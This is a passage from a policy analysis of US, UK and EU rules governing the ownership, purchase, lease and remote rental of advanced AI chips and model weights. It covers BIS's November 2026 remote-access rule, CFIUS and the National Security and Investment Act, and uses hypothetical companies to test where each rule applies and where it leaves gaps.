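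Under BIS's Red Flag 29, a seller that knows a foreign customer has a listed owner must find out how large the stake is. If the seller cannot, it needs a licence to go ahead, on the terms that apply to that owner, unless an exception is available. The application has to name the listed owner, describe the seller's checks and explain why they failed. If BIS finds that the stake is below half, it returns the application with a note that no licence is required.

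This works well against the problem of registries that don't disclose owners, because it puts pressure on M, which knows who its shareholders are. M can either show the supplier its ownership records or wait for a licence that BIS may well deny.

The duty applies only if the seller knows that the customer has a listed owner, and a nominee's name on the share register does not reveal one. For those cases BIS relies on strict liability, so a seller breaks the rule by shipping to a covered company even without knowing who the owners were. The seller's knowledge affects only the size of the penalty.

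Exporters' lawyers think this asks too much. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that no screening tool has complete ownership data, and doubts that full compliance would be feasible if BIS punished companies whose tools had found nothing. ArentFox Schiff asks what happens to a license application if BIS can't determine the ownership percentages either. Davis Polk notes that a lapse in government funding had halted most BIS licensing work when the rule came in, so sellers could not count on getting doubts resolved.

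BIS estimated that the rule would bring 245 more licence applications a year, and 35 more requests from companies asking to be excluded. Those numbers are small for US trade, but they leave out most of the work. Sellers also have to check who owns the many customers for whom no application turns out to be needed.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this duty still applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues regardless. That seems to conflict with the Federal Register notice, which suspended the amendment that created Red Flag 29 along with the rest of the rule. The older prohibitions on knowingly supplying a listed company through a front still apply, so a seller that stopped checking altogether would risk violating them.

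### Owners of customers, and customers of customers

Ownership tests also have to apply to a particular transaction. The original M and R both pass the two tests honestly, and under the 2009 interpretation nobody has to check who owns S when it rents the chips. The November 2026 rule extends the ownership check to the data centre's customers.

Neither test prevents X from buying M. A purchase would affect M's next order of chips, but the 2,000 already in its racks would stay there under X's control unless some government had the power to review the purchase.

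## The case for reviewing purchases of shares and assets

If X bought M, it would gain 2,000 chips without ordering any. The third of the four views is that a government should review such a purchase before it closes, and block it or attach conditions if the buyer is a risk.

One reason to review ownership at the time of purchase is that the buyer then needs something from the government. A chip distributor that doubts a customer's share register can only ask questions, whereas a screening authority can hold up the deal until it has answers and can punish false ones. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) requires the chief executive or another authorised person to certify that a filing is accurate and complete, including its information about parents and subsidiaries. The penalties for false statements to the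 US government apply.

Unlike ordering servers, owning M would also let X decide who rents M's chips, which engineers keep their jobs and whether anyone reports a suspicious customer. The purchase would be hard to undo, because a government can order X to sell its shares but can't take back what X learned or be sure that X has deleted every copy of a model.

Reviewers also judge one deal at a time, so they don't have to treat a Shanghai supermarket chain like a military contractor. US officials must base any action on the threat from the buyer (its intent and capability), the vulnerability of the business, and the consequences for national security if the buyer exploited that vulnerability. Even if X looked threatening, its purchase of a firm that paints shop signs would probably go through because there would be little to exploit.

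This discretion makes the result of a review hard for companies to predict. The Treasury Department declined to define "national security" when a commenter pointed out that the rules didn't. British law doesn't define it either. In *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* (RUSI, September 2026), Dan Spacie argued that it is uncertain which capabilities the new British government will decide the country must control.

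### Indirect control under the US rules

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury Secretary. It can review any transaction that could give a foreign person control of a US business. It can clear the deal, negotiate conditions or refer the case to the President, who can block it.

A "foreign person" includes any entity that a foreign person controls or could control, and the definition applies at each level of a chain of control. If a foreign person owned a Delaware company that owned a Texas company, both companies would be foreign persons.

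President Trump used this power on 2 January 2026 against HieFo, a Delaware company that had bought chip and wafer businesses from the manufacturer Emcore in 2024. His order described HieFo as controlled by a Chinese citizen and gave it 180 days to sell the businesses. HieFo had owned them for 20 months when he issued the order, so he intervened long after the supposedly best time to do so.

CFIUS does not count to 50 percent. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses it, and it can come from a majority of the votes, a dominant minority, board seats, a contract or other means. The Treasury Department's examples show how little the percentage can matter:

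| Foreign buyer's stake in a US business | What comes with it | Does the buyer gain control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Right to terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Veto over the dismissal of senior executives, among other things | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | Standard minority protections and a binding promise to stay passive | No |
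| 50% | A promise not to use its votes for ten years | It could, so CFIUS can review the deal |

Several of the ways round the Affiliates Rule would not prevent a CFIUS review. If X bought 49 percent of a US data centre and the right to choose its chief executive, it would have control. If X bought 10 percent and gained that right a year later, CFIUS could review the change in rights even if X had bought no more shares. CFIUS cannot normally review a loan, but it can review one that lets the lender appoint most of the board and collect dividends. It will also look at an ordinary loan once a default creates a significant possibility that the lender will take over the business.

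The rules also cover purchases through nominees. In one of the Treasury Department's examples, a foreign company gives money to a US citizen, who buys all the shares of a US business on its behalf under an informal arrangement. CFIUS can review that purchase as an attempt to evade the law, but someone must first discover the arrangement.

A chip distributor could hardly apply such a test, but CFIUS officials can ask for the contracts and take weeks over a single buyer.

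In 2018 Congress extended CFIUS's reach to some investments that don't give the investor control. The business must be involved with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, and the investor must get more than a financial stake, such as a board observer seat or access to unpublished technical information. Advanced AI chips are critical technologies, so a small stake in a chip designer can qualify. A stake in a data centre that only uses the chips probably doesn't qualify on that basis, because the definition covers companies that produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop the technology. The Treasury Department's examples exclude a manufacturer that buys a critical-technology component and only checks that it fits.

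Parties can usually choose whether to notify CFIUS, but some deals involving critical technologies require a filing 30 days before completion. In 2020, the Treasury Department linked this requirement to whether the technology would need an export licence, so export controls now help determine whether an investor has to file.

### Why M is outside CFIUS

CFIUS can review a purchase of control only if the target is a US business, which means an entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, whoever owns it. M's data centre is in Malaysia and might not meet that definition even with American customers. In one example, a foreign company is not a US business even though it licenses technology to an American company and gives remote technical support to customers in the United States, where it has no staff or assets. A data centre in Malaysia that sells computing time to Americans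 looks similar.

CFIUS may be unable to review the sale of a foreign data centre even if an American company owns it. CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, a copy of the rules as they stood in February 2026, gives the example of a foreign buyer that acquires a US company's branch office located entirely outside the United States. CFIUS cannot review that sale as a purchase of control. On the same reasoning, an American cloud company could sell its Malaysian data centre to S without CFIUS review, provided that the sale included no business in the United States.

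The export rules would still apply to the chips, so selling the servers to S would need a licence. But the seller might own the data centre through a Malaysian company and sell that company's shares instead. The servers would then have the same legal owner and stay in the same racks, and it is much less clear that the sale would count as a transfer.

X could also avoid buying a business by building a new data centre in Virginia, hiring its own staff and buying its own equipment. Under the rules, this would be a greenfield investment, not a purchase of a US business. CFIUS has a separate power over the purchase or lease of certain land and buildings, set out in the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020), but that power does not cover the chips inside.

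### Assets, leases and licences in the United States

A buyer can take over a business by acquiring its assets instead of its shares. CFIUS can review an asset purchase if the assets amount to a US business. In the examples in CustomsMobile's copy of the rules, a foreign company that buys only an empty warehouse has not bought a business, but it has if it also buys the equipment, customer list and inventory software and takes on the staff.

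By that standard, S could probably buy 250 servers from an American data centre without a review. If the deal included the hall, the technicians and the customer contracts, CFIUS could review it. Closing the business shortly before the sale doesn't prevent a review. In another example, the seller had stopped production a week earlier but still had its employees, know-how and customer relationships, and CFIUS could review the sale. Taking the assets abroad afterwards doesn't prevent a review either.

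The rules treat software in a similar way. A foreign company that buys only a program has not acquired a US business, but it has if it also gets the customer lists, branding, domain names and so on. A model's weights are more like the program. If an American developer sold S only a copy of them, the example suggests that CFIUS would have no power over the sale as a purchase of control. This is odd, since the weights may be worth more to X than the rest of the developer's business.

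A licence is even less like a purchase. In a Treasury Department example, a foreign company can contract to buy a US manufacturer's whole annual production of armoured personnel carriers, or license the technology to make them itself, without creating a control transaction. If it acquires the manufacturer's factories, staff, technology and customer lists, CFIUS can review the deal. An exclusive licence to a model's weights therefore seems to fall outside CFIUS review, unless it comes with an investment or with enough of the developer's business. Export controls would be a separate obstacle to licensing the armoured vehicle technology, but the US government has repealed its export control on weights.

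Leases are harder to classify. The rules treat a long-term lease as a transaction if the tenant makes substantially all the business decisions about the leased entity, "as if it were the owner". A long term is not enough by itself. In the Treasury Department's example, a foreign company's 99-year concession to operate a toll road is not a transaction, because the American company remains responsible for safety and security, monitors the operator and can terminate the agreement if the operator breaks its terms.

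Whether CFIUS could review a ten-year lease of a data hall would depend on its terms. If the landlord ran the power, cooling and security and could end the lease for misuse, the toll-road example suggests that CFIUS couldn't review it. If S chose the customers, hired the staff and bought the equipment, S would look much more like an owner. A lawyer trying to keep the lease out of CFIUS review would know fairly well which duties to leave with the landlord.

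### Shares under the UK Act

British law goes further on assets. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since January 2022, allows a minister to call in a deal for review if he reasonably suspects a "trigger event" that may create a risk to national security. A trigger event happens when someone gains control of a qualifying entity or asset.

Under the Act, a buyer gains control of a company when its share of the capital or votes rises above 25 percent, rises above 50 percent or reaches 75 percent. It also gains control if its votes let it pass or block any class of resolution governing the company, or if it becomes able to materially influence the company's policy. The material influence test has no minimum shareholding, so it can cover a smaller stake combined with a board seat or a strong commercial position.

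Under Schedule 1 of the Act, a person with a majority stake in a company is treated as also holding the shares that company owns in other companies. In the HoldCo example, Britain would therefore attribute HoldCo's full 40 percent stake in M to A, as BIS does, but would not add B's 15 percent unless A and B were connected or acting together. The Schedule also treats a person with dominant influence over a company as having a majority stake in it, so cutting A's stake in HoldCo to 49 percent would be a less reliable way to avoid attribution than under BIS's rule.

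Britain's best-known chip case involved an intermediary in the EU. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab in Wales from 14 to 100 percent in July 2021. The Act was not yet in force, but it lets ministers call in acquisitions made on or after 12 November 2020. In November 2022 the Business Secretary ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the company.

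The British definition of a target is also wider than the American one. A foreign company qualifies if it carries on activities in the United Kingdom or supplies goods or services to people there. M could qualify by renting chips to a customer in Manchester, even though having an American customer probably wouldn't make it a US business.

### When using an asset counts as controlling it

Qualifying assets are land, movable property and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. The Act's examples of the last group include trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software. The Act does not mention model weights, but they very likely qualify because they are information with economic value.

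A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest in it, or in relation to it, that lets them use the asset or direct how others use it, or do either to a greater extent than before. Nadhim Zahawi, then a business minister, explained this test to a parliamentary committee in December 2020, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 9* (2020). Use includes exploiting, altering, disposing of and destroying the asset.

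The Act uses "control" more broadly than usual. A tenant who may use a building gains control of it, though the landlord still owns it. A company that gets a licence to run a program gains control of the program, even if a hundred others have the same licence. An existing licensee that pays to run the program on more machines gains control again, since it can use the program to a greater extent. Read literally, the Act might even cover hourly rental of chips, if the customer acquires a right in relation to the machines.

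Ministers have applied the test to a licence. In July 2022 the Business Secretary blocked an agreement under which the University of Manchester would have licensed vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The Chinese company would not have bought any part of the university or the technology itself. A licence to model weights would raise the same legal question.

The main limit is that land or movable property abroad qualifies only if someone uses it in connection with activities in the United Kingdom or with supplying goods or services to people there. The same condition applies to information, wherever it is. M's servers would qualify while they served British customers. Individuals who acquire something outside their trade or business are also exempt, so ministers can't call in a student's purchase of a laptop, but the exemption doesn't cover land or items on certain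 export control lists.

Such a wide test would be unworkable if every licensee had to ask permission. Britain avoids this by requiring parties to notify the government of only some deals, while allowing ministers to call in a much larger number for review.

### Mandatory notice, the call-in power and the new AI definition

A buyer needs advance approval only if an entity carries on specified activities in the United Kingdom and the buyer acquires shares or votes in it above the thresholds, or enough votes to pass or block its resolutions. Regulations list those activities in 17 areas, including AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure. Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021* explains that a deal completed without a required approval is void and that the buyer may face civil and criminal penalties.

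Buyers do not have to notify the government when they purchase assets or acquire a stake that brings only material influence, although ministers can make notification mandatory for some asset purchases by regulation. Ministers can still call these deals in for up to five years after they happen, provided they do so within six months of learning about them. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer skipped a mandatory notice.

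In July 2025 the UK government proposed new definitions of the sensitive activities. It published its final plans in March 2026, in the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The July draft would have excluded companies that use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool from the AI definition, but respondents said it was still too broad. Some wanted a threshold for computing power, and others wanted an explicit exemption for companies that license someone else's AI without developing it further.

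The government accepted the second suggestion. The new definition will focus on companies that create or modify AI systems, and will exclude the use of licensed third-party systems and some routine testing and changes. Mandatory notification should therefore no longer apply in most cases to a company that merely runs a chatbot for its customers, but will still apply to a model developer. The changes listed in the government's response include no computing threshold.

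By contrast, the government plans to add all data centres run by third parties, along with certain cloud and managed service providers. Respondents asked for a minimum size, but the government refused, partly because one buyer could acquire many small data centres that together mattered. This is a weakness of thresholds in general. A separate semiconductors schedule will absorb the computing hardware schedule.

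None of this appears to be law yet. The UK government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* confirms that the current rules remain until secondary legislation takes effect. According to Mondaq's account, written after the government's July 2026 annual report, ministers had not yet laid that legislation before Parliament. Until it takes effect, a buyer of a commercial data centre may not have to notify the government, depending on what the centre does and for whom.

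### How often Britain intervenes

Investment screening in the UK appears to stop few deals. The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026 and, of those it reviewed, cleared 95.6 percent without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It made nine final orders, which impose conditions on a deal or block it, and blocked only one deal. Three of the nine orders involved data infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *Fifth NSI Act Annual Report*, so acquisitions of data centres or cloud businesses are already a concern for the government.

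Chinese buyers accounted for about 2 percent of accepted notifications but about 30 percent of the 60 call-ins, which is about 18 call-ins against perhaps 25 notifications. The figures are rounded, and some call-ins concern deals that nobody notified, but a Chinese buyer seems more likely than not to face a full review. For other buyers the chance is around one in thirty.

This could mean that officials are finding the risky deals, or that they start from the buyer's nationality and look for a reason afterwards. The published record doesn't show which. Mondaq's *Insights From The Latest UK National Security And Investment Act Report* criticizes the annual report for not explaining which concerns led to particular call-ins or what conditions the final orders imposed. It also reports that six of the call-ins, or 10 percent, were acquisitions that the parties had not notified. Officials do look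 for such deals, but there is no way to know how many they miss.

### The European Union and investors already inside it

EU member states screen investments under their own laws, and no EU body can block a purchase. The current EU regulation, adopted in 2019, mainly requires member states to exchange information and lets the European Commission give an opinion.

The 2019 regulation covers investors from outside the EU, so X could try to avoid it by setting up a company in Amsterdam and using that company to buy a data centre in Germany. The Court of Justice considered a similar structure in July 2023 in a case about Xella, a Hungarian company whose chain of owners ran through Germany and Luxembourg to Bermuda. Hungary had blocked its purchase of a firm that quarried gravel, sand and clay. The Court held that, leaving aside attempts to evade screening, having an ultimate owner outside the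 EU was not enough to bring an EU company's purchase under the regulation. It also found that securing a local supply of gravel did not justify restricting the company's freedom to invest.

A case about AI chips might have ended differently, since the security argument would be much stronger. But a government would have to win that argument under its own law and EU treaty rules, which would make it hard to stop a quick sale.

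The Commission proposed a replacement for the 2019 regulation in January 2024, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. The agreed text requires every member state to have a screening system and to screen investments in a common list of sensitive sectors, including AI and semiconductors. It also covers investments by EU companies that investors from outside the EU control, so X's Amsterdam company would no longer be treated as an ordinary Dutch buyer. Member states will still make the decisions. The new rules will apply more than a year after they enter into force, so the 2019 regulation still governs in late 2026.

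### Four deals

Suppose first that M's data centre were in the country doing the review and that M had also trained its own model. S proposes each deal on X's behalf.

| Deal | United States | United Kingdom | EU member state, under the 2019 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S buys 30% of M | Reviewable if the stake or its terms could bring control; otherwise only for sensitive businesses and certain rights | Reviewable, since S passes 25%; mandatory notice only for specified activities | National law decides; S is a non-EU investor |
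| S buys the 250 servers and nothing else | Probably not reviewable | Reviewable; no mandatory notice | National law decides; equipment alone fits the EU definition of investment poorly |
| S leases a whole hall for ten years | Reviewable if S runs it as if it were the owner; some sites fall under the real estate rules | Reviewable; no mandatory notice | National law decides |
| S takes an exclusive licence to the weights | Probably not reviewable | Reviewable; no mandatory notice | National law decides; a licence alone fits the EU definition poorly |

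The American answers depend on whether S is taking over a business, while the British ones depend on whether S gains a new ability to use something. The British test suits AI much better, because X needs to use the chips or the weights and may have no interest in M as a company. But the test is broad, and officials can't review every lease and licence in the country, so for these deals they depend on voluntary notices, tips and their own monitoring.

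With M back in Malaysia, most of the table no longer applies. CFIUS could not review any of the four deals. EU governments could screen them only if M had a business in Europe. Britain could claim jurisdiction if M served British customers, but it would have to enforce any order against a Malaysian company and a Singaporean buyer that might have no assets in Britain.

US export law would fill part of the gap. M would need a licence to sell S the servers, and arguably to lease it a hall containing them. The share purchase is the best deal for X. A 30 percent stake would not move M's headquarters, and it would not give M a new ultimate parent if the Malaysian owners kept the other 70 percent together. M could keep ordering advanced chips as an unrestricted company, with X as a large shareholder and perhaps a customer. Only Malaysia would be well placed to refuse the purchase, and if it did,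 X could still ask M for a rental contract.

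## The case for licensing the use of chips: the US rule of November 2026

If X rents M's chips through S, no server moves and M's owners stay the same, so a screening authority has no purchase by X to review. Supporters of the last of the four views want a licence to depend on who uses the chips and for what. M would then need a government's permission before renting a large number of chips to S, just as the chipmaker needs permission to ship them to Shanghai.

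Their main argument is that X can train as strong a model on chips in Malaysia as on the same chips at home, and once it has downloaded the weights it no longer depends on M. The rental is therefore the last point at which anyone outside China can refuse. In the preamble to its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that models trained or run on this much computing power could support cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms, disinformation and the development of weapons of mass destruction. It called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since X and S already needed a licence to receive the chips.

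The obvious difficulty, raised in the 2009 advisory opinion, is that a provider cannot see what its customers run. BIS mostly avoided it by setting a limit on the amount of computing power, which M can count, instead of asking what X intends to do with it. The parts of the rule that depend on purpose are much harder to apply.

BIS added an end-use control, section 744.24, to the EAR. An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on what an item will be used for. The licence is for exporting, reexporting or transferring chips, not for renting them out, and a rental matters because it is the chips' intended use. Lawyers dispute whether Congress gave BIS the power to regulate rentals in this way.

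### Where the line falls

Section 744.24 covers the whole group of advanced chips, servers and related items except high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that sits beside an AI chip). A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer a covered item if it knows the item is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. No licence exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise, according to the National Law Review (2026).

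The control applies equally to data centres in any foreign country, whether Germany or Malaysia, but not to those in the United States. According to the National Law Review, a chip in an American data centre has not left the country, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. X could therefore rent 2,000 chips in Virginia without triggering section 744.24.

Lawyers disagree about how many countries are in Country Group D:5. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24, two more than the National Law Review. China is in the group under either count, so X and S are restricted companies.

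The control applies to the whole data centre, not to each server. Suppose M rents 800 H100s to S, then orders one more server for a Malaysian hospital. Under the wording that the National Law Review quotes, the supplier needs a licence for the hospital's server too, because it is going to a data centre that "is providing" more than the limit to a restricted company. Serving a large Chinese customer could therefore make it harder for M to get chips for all its other customers, which gives M a strong reason to turn S away.

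The limit is easy to work out for an H100, with its TPP of 15,832. Renting 757 of them gives a customer 11,984,824 TPP, which is under the limit, and renting 758 gives 12,000,656, which is over. The National Law Review did the same sum for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
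| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 |

These amounts are small compared with those in earlier American policy. The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for each customer would have been more than twice as large. In guidance from May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The 95 servers needed to hold 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, at roughly 10 kilowatts each.

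The limit does not depend on how long the chips are rented, because TPP is a rate. If S rented all 2,000 of M's chips for three days, M would need a licence. If S rented 757 of them for three years, M would not, although S would get about 138 times as much computing. X would need longer to train a large model, but it could still do so. M already bills its customers by the month, so BIS could have set a limit on chip-hours without asking M to collect much new information. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the threshold among the points companies should consider commenting on. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

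### Linked sites and several customers

Suppose S rents 700 H100s from M, which come to 11.08 million TPP. S then asks for 100 more, and M supplies them from a second site it runs in Indonesia. The 800 chips come to 12.67 million TPP, so M has exceeded the threshold if the two sites count as "linked data centers".

Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) quotes the definition as covering separate data centres whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A digital connection between them is enough. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) concludes that a cloud company cannot avoid the limit by spreading its computing over many buildings. Large cloud companies typically run their sites as one system, so the limit probably applies to everything they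 rent to restricted companies.

M could respond by disconnecting its sites from each other. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they provide to restricted companies from the rest. If M's Indonesian site had its own network and customer accounts, S's 100 chips there would arguably not be added to its 700 in Malaysia.

It would be simpler for X to use two operators. S could rent 700 H100s from M and 700 from an unrelated company in Thailand, for a total of 22.2 million TPP. Neither operator would be over the limit, because it applies to the total each data centre provides, not the total each customer receives. X would probably struggle to train a single model across two unconnected data centres, but it could train two models, or train one while running another. A limit per customer would prevent this, but no operator could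 apply it alone, since M doesn't know what S rents in Thailand.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), also criticises the rule for not settling whether M must add together what it provides to separate restricted customers. If S and an unrelated Chinese bank each rent 400 H100s from M, each has 6.3 million TPP and together they have 12.67 million.

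BIS's wording supports both readings. One passage of the preamble describes computing power provided to "an entity" with its headquarters in a restricted country, while another refers to "companies". Law firms also give different advice. Katten tells operators to track the computing power allocated to each customer group, which suggests a separate limit for each. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer tells them to find a way to measure it across all their customers.

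If M counts each customer separately, it could rent out its whole data centre to three unrelated Chinese companies, none with more than 667 chips, and never need a licence, which would defeat much of the purpose of the rule. If M adds its customers together, a supermarket that rents a single server could push M over the limit because of what other customers are renting. Adding customers together fits BIS's stated aim better, and a cautious operator will probably do so. BIS does not appear to have said which reading is correct.

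### Computing for somebody else's customer

The words "to or for" extend the control beyond customers who log in themselves. Suppose T, a French company with French owners, rents 1,000 H100s from M and uses them to train a model that X has ordered. X has no account with M and never uses the chips itself. BIS wrote in the preamble that the control applies if the supplier knows that an unrestricted customer is training or helping to train models for a restricted company, or providing models to one.

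Without the first of these, X could easily get round the rule by giving T its data and instructions and having T do the rest. The second covers joint projects, in which X's engineers might design the model while T's run the training.

The third is much wider. Suppose T trains a general translation model for its own business and sells it to fifty companies, one of which is a bank in Shanghai. T is then providing a model to a restricted company. On a literal reading, T's whole rental of 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP, counts as computing for the bank, and M needs a licence. On a narrower reading, only the computing that serves the bank counts, which might be a handful of chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement as covering remote access used "to train or supply models" that restricted companies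 receive, which is closer to the literal reading.

These three cases appear in the preamble, not in the regulation itself. A preamble is good evidence of how BIS will apply its rule, but a company charged with a violation could argue that the legal text does not cover these cases.

M knows how many chips T has rented, but it can only find out whom T works for by asking T. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centres may have to amend their contracts with customers, and that those customers may have to amend their own terms of service, before anyone can answer that question.

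### When a rental becomes a transfer

M may have bought all of its chips lawfully, years before S asked to rent any. If the rule applied only when chips crossed a border, it would not cover those 2,000 chips. BIS closed that gap by treating a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer (in-country). When M gives S access to 800 H100s, M legally makes a transfer, even though the servers stay in the same racks and M still owns them.

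For large rentals, that settles the older argument about whether a new tenant is a new end user of a chip that has not moved. M no longer has to decide, because a change in the use is enough.

M is then responsible for getting the licence. According to Steptoe, the control applies to anyone in possession of the chips, whether or not they took part in the original export. M is therefore covered even if R imported the servers and M never made any promise to the chipmaker. The control covers both owners and operators, so a company that ran the hall under contract while someone else owned the machines could also be responsible.

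From 19 November 2026, a supplier that ships covered items without a licence must also warn the recipient that switching to a restricted use later will need BIS's permission. According to Katten, the warning must be in writing. The control also applies to M's existing servers, which came without this warning. BIS can also notify a company directly that a particular transaction needs a licence, and the company can't then claim it didn't know.

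R's resale of computing time is harder to classify. If M sold R a year's use of 800 chips and R resold it to S, M would be providing S with indirect access, which BIS expressly covers. R would not possess any of the chips, but BIS's phrase "other party making the transfer" might be broad enough to include it. The rule applies more clearly to M, but only if M knows about S. If M honestly believed that R was renting the chips out to Singaporean hospitals, it would have no duty to apply for a license.

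Building the chips into another product does not get around the controls either. Under the de minimis rule, the EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product if US parts make up less than a set share of its value. A company cannot rely on that rule here if it knows, at any point in the chain, that the product will go to a restricted use. The change probably makes little difference to an ordinary AI server, because the chips account for most of its value. It could matter for a prefabricated data hall, where the chips may be a smaller share.

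BIS will consider applications case by case, whereas it presumes it will refuse a license for a direct sale of B200s to S. M might therefore get permission to rent S chips that S could not buy. This makes sense if M's ability to cut off S makes a rental less dangerous than a sale, which was the security argument for not restricting rentals. But M can infer very little about its chances from the phrase "case by case".

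### Checks on customers two layers down

The chipmaker needs a licence only if it knows what M will do with the chips. M has good reason not to volunteer the name of a Chinese customer, so BIS added a note to section 744.24 that makes it risky for the chipmaker not to ask.

Under the note, BIS expects the chipmaker to obtain information from M about how M checks its own customers, and to be able to produce that information. M must check whether persons based in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. The National Law Review calls this due diligence "two layers deep" because the chipmaker must know about both M and M's customers.

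M may refuse to answer, perhaps because it has promised its customers confidentiality, or be unable to answer because a customer has hidden its owners. Under the note, the missing information is a red flag, and the chipmaker is presumed to know of a restricted use. It then needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt before it ships. An honest chipmaker with no evidence against M would therefore need a licence, just like one that knew about S.

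The Affiliates Rule's Red Flag 29 is similar, but it applies only once a seller knows that a customer has a listed owner. Here the chipmaker has to ask every foreign data centre that buys its covered chips. That makes the check much harder to avoid, but it also creates a lot of work for operators that have never had a Chinese customer.

BIS wrote that it wanted ownership checks to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Suppose X sells 51 percent of S to S's managers but keeps the right to choose S's chief executive. M's check should reveal X's influence, but it is less clear what M must do next. The licence requirement applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country, and X may no longer be S's parent.

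Holland & Knight thinks that, under the note, both control and ownership matter in deciding who the ultimate parent is. Jones Day goes further and describes the requirement itself as covering companies "owned or controlled" from China. If they are right, the restructuring achieves nothing. Otherwise, M must look for links that do not by themselves make its customer restricted, though it could still treat them as grounds for more questions.

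The two layers also miss some of the people the rule is meant to catch. If R resells M's computing time to S, M can truthfully report a Singaporean-owned customer, and the chipmaker's records will show no problem. The prohibition on indirect access extends to S, but the checks the note describes would end at R. M would still be in trouble if it ignored strong signs that R was a front, and Katten lists "an opaque reseller or broker arrangement" among what can trigger the licence requirement.

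A careful operator will therefore ask R more questions than the note requires. Katten recommends contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and allow audits, suspension and termination. It also advises lenders to include export controls in their checks before financing a data centre, because a borrower that loses its supply of chips may be unable to repay.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

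Section 744.24 exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks which products a shop displays or which videos an app plays next. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. BIS's reason is that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

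A Chinese-owned shopping app could therefore rent 1,500 H100s from M to choose what to show its customers. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, including who the customer is, how much aggregate TPP it gets and what checks the supplier made.

The exclusion does not cover anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exclusion does not extend to systems that incorporate generative models. This may rule out more than BIS intended. If the shopping app used a language model to read product descriptions before ranking them, it might no longer qualify, even though it would show customers only a list of shoes.

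The exclusion also brings back the problem that the TPP limit avoids, which is that M may have no way of telling what the chips are used for. The same chips can rank shoes in the afternoon and train a language model at night. BIS will have a filing that states the purpose, which will help it prosecute a customer that lied but will not necessarily reveal the lie.

Katten found a contradiction in the rule's preamble. In one passage, BIS writes that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence. In another, it writes that the licence requirement "will not apply" to these systems. The regulation itself excludes them, so the second statement is probably correct, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

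### Contracts that were already running

If M had been renting 1,000 H100s to S since 2025 and changed nothing after the rule took effect, the provision that treats a change of use as a transfer might not apply. BIS covered this case separately in section 744.24(b)(3). A data centre that was already providing "a significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". The 90 days run from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027.

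Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that M must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. M cannot control how long BIS takes. If BIS received M's application on 4 January, it would have 44 days to decide on a kind of licence it has never issued before.

The same firm criticises BIS for leaving "significant volume of compute power" undefined. If the phrase means less than 12 million TPP, M might need a licence for 600 chips that it already rents to S, even though it could start a new rental of the same size without one. Most of the other law firms do not see a problem. Jones Day, Steptoe and Katten all describe the deadline as applying to data centres above the 12 million threshold, and Morrison Foerster uses "significant" as a name for that amount. Their reading is more natural, because BIS uses the phrase throughout the preamble for the computing power that the rule restricts,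 but BIS could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

The penalty is unclear as well. "Future export restrictions" seems to mean that M's next order could be restricted, not that M has broken the law. M might read it as a choice between keeping S and keeping its supply of chips. Morrison Foerster and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer both say that the provision's scope is uncertain, and the latter asks how it fits with a licence requirement that otherwise applies only to transactions. An operator that relied on this ambiguous phrase to keep S without a licence would be taking a serious risk.

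Goods already on their way when the rule took effect get a shorter period of 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

### The older test for primary users

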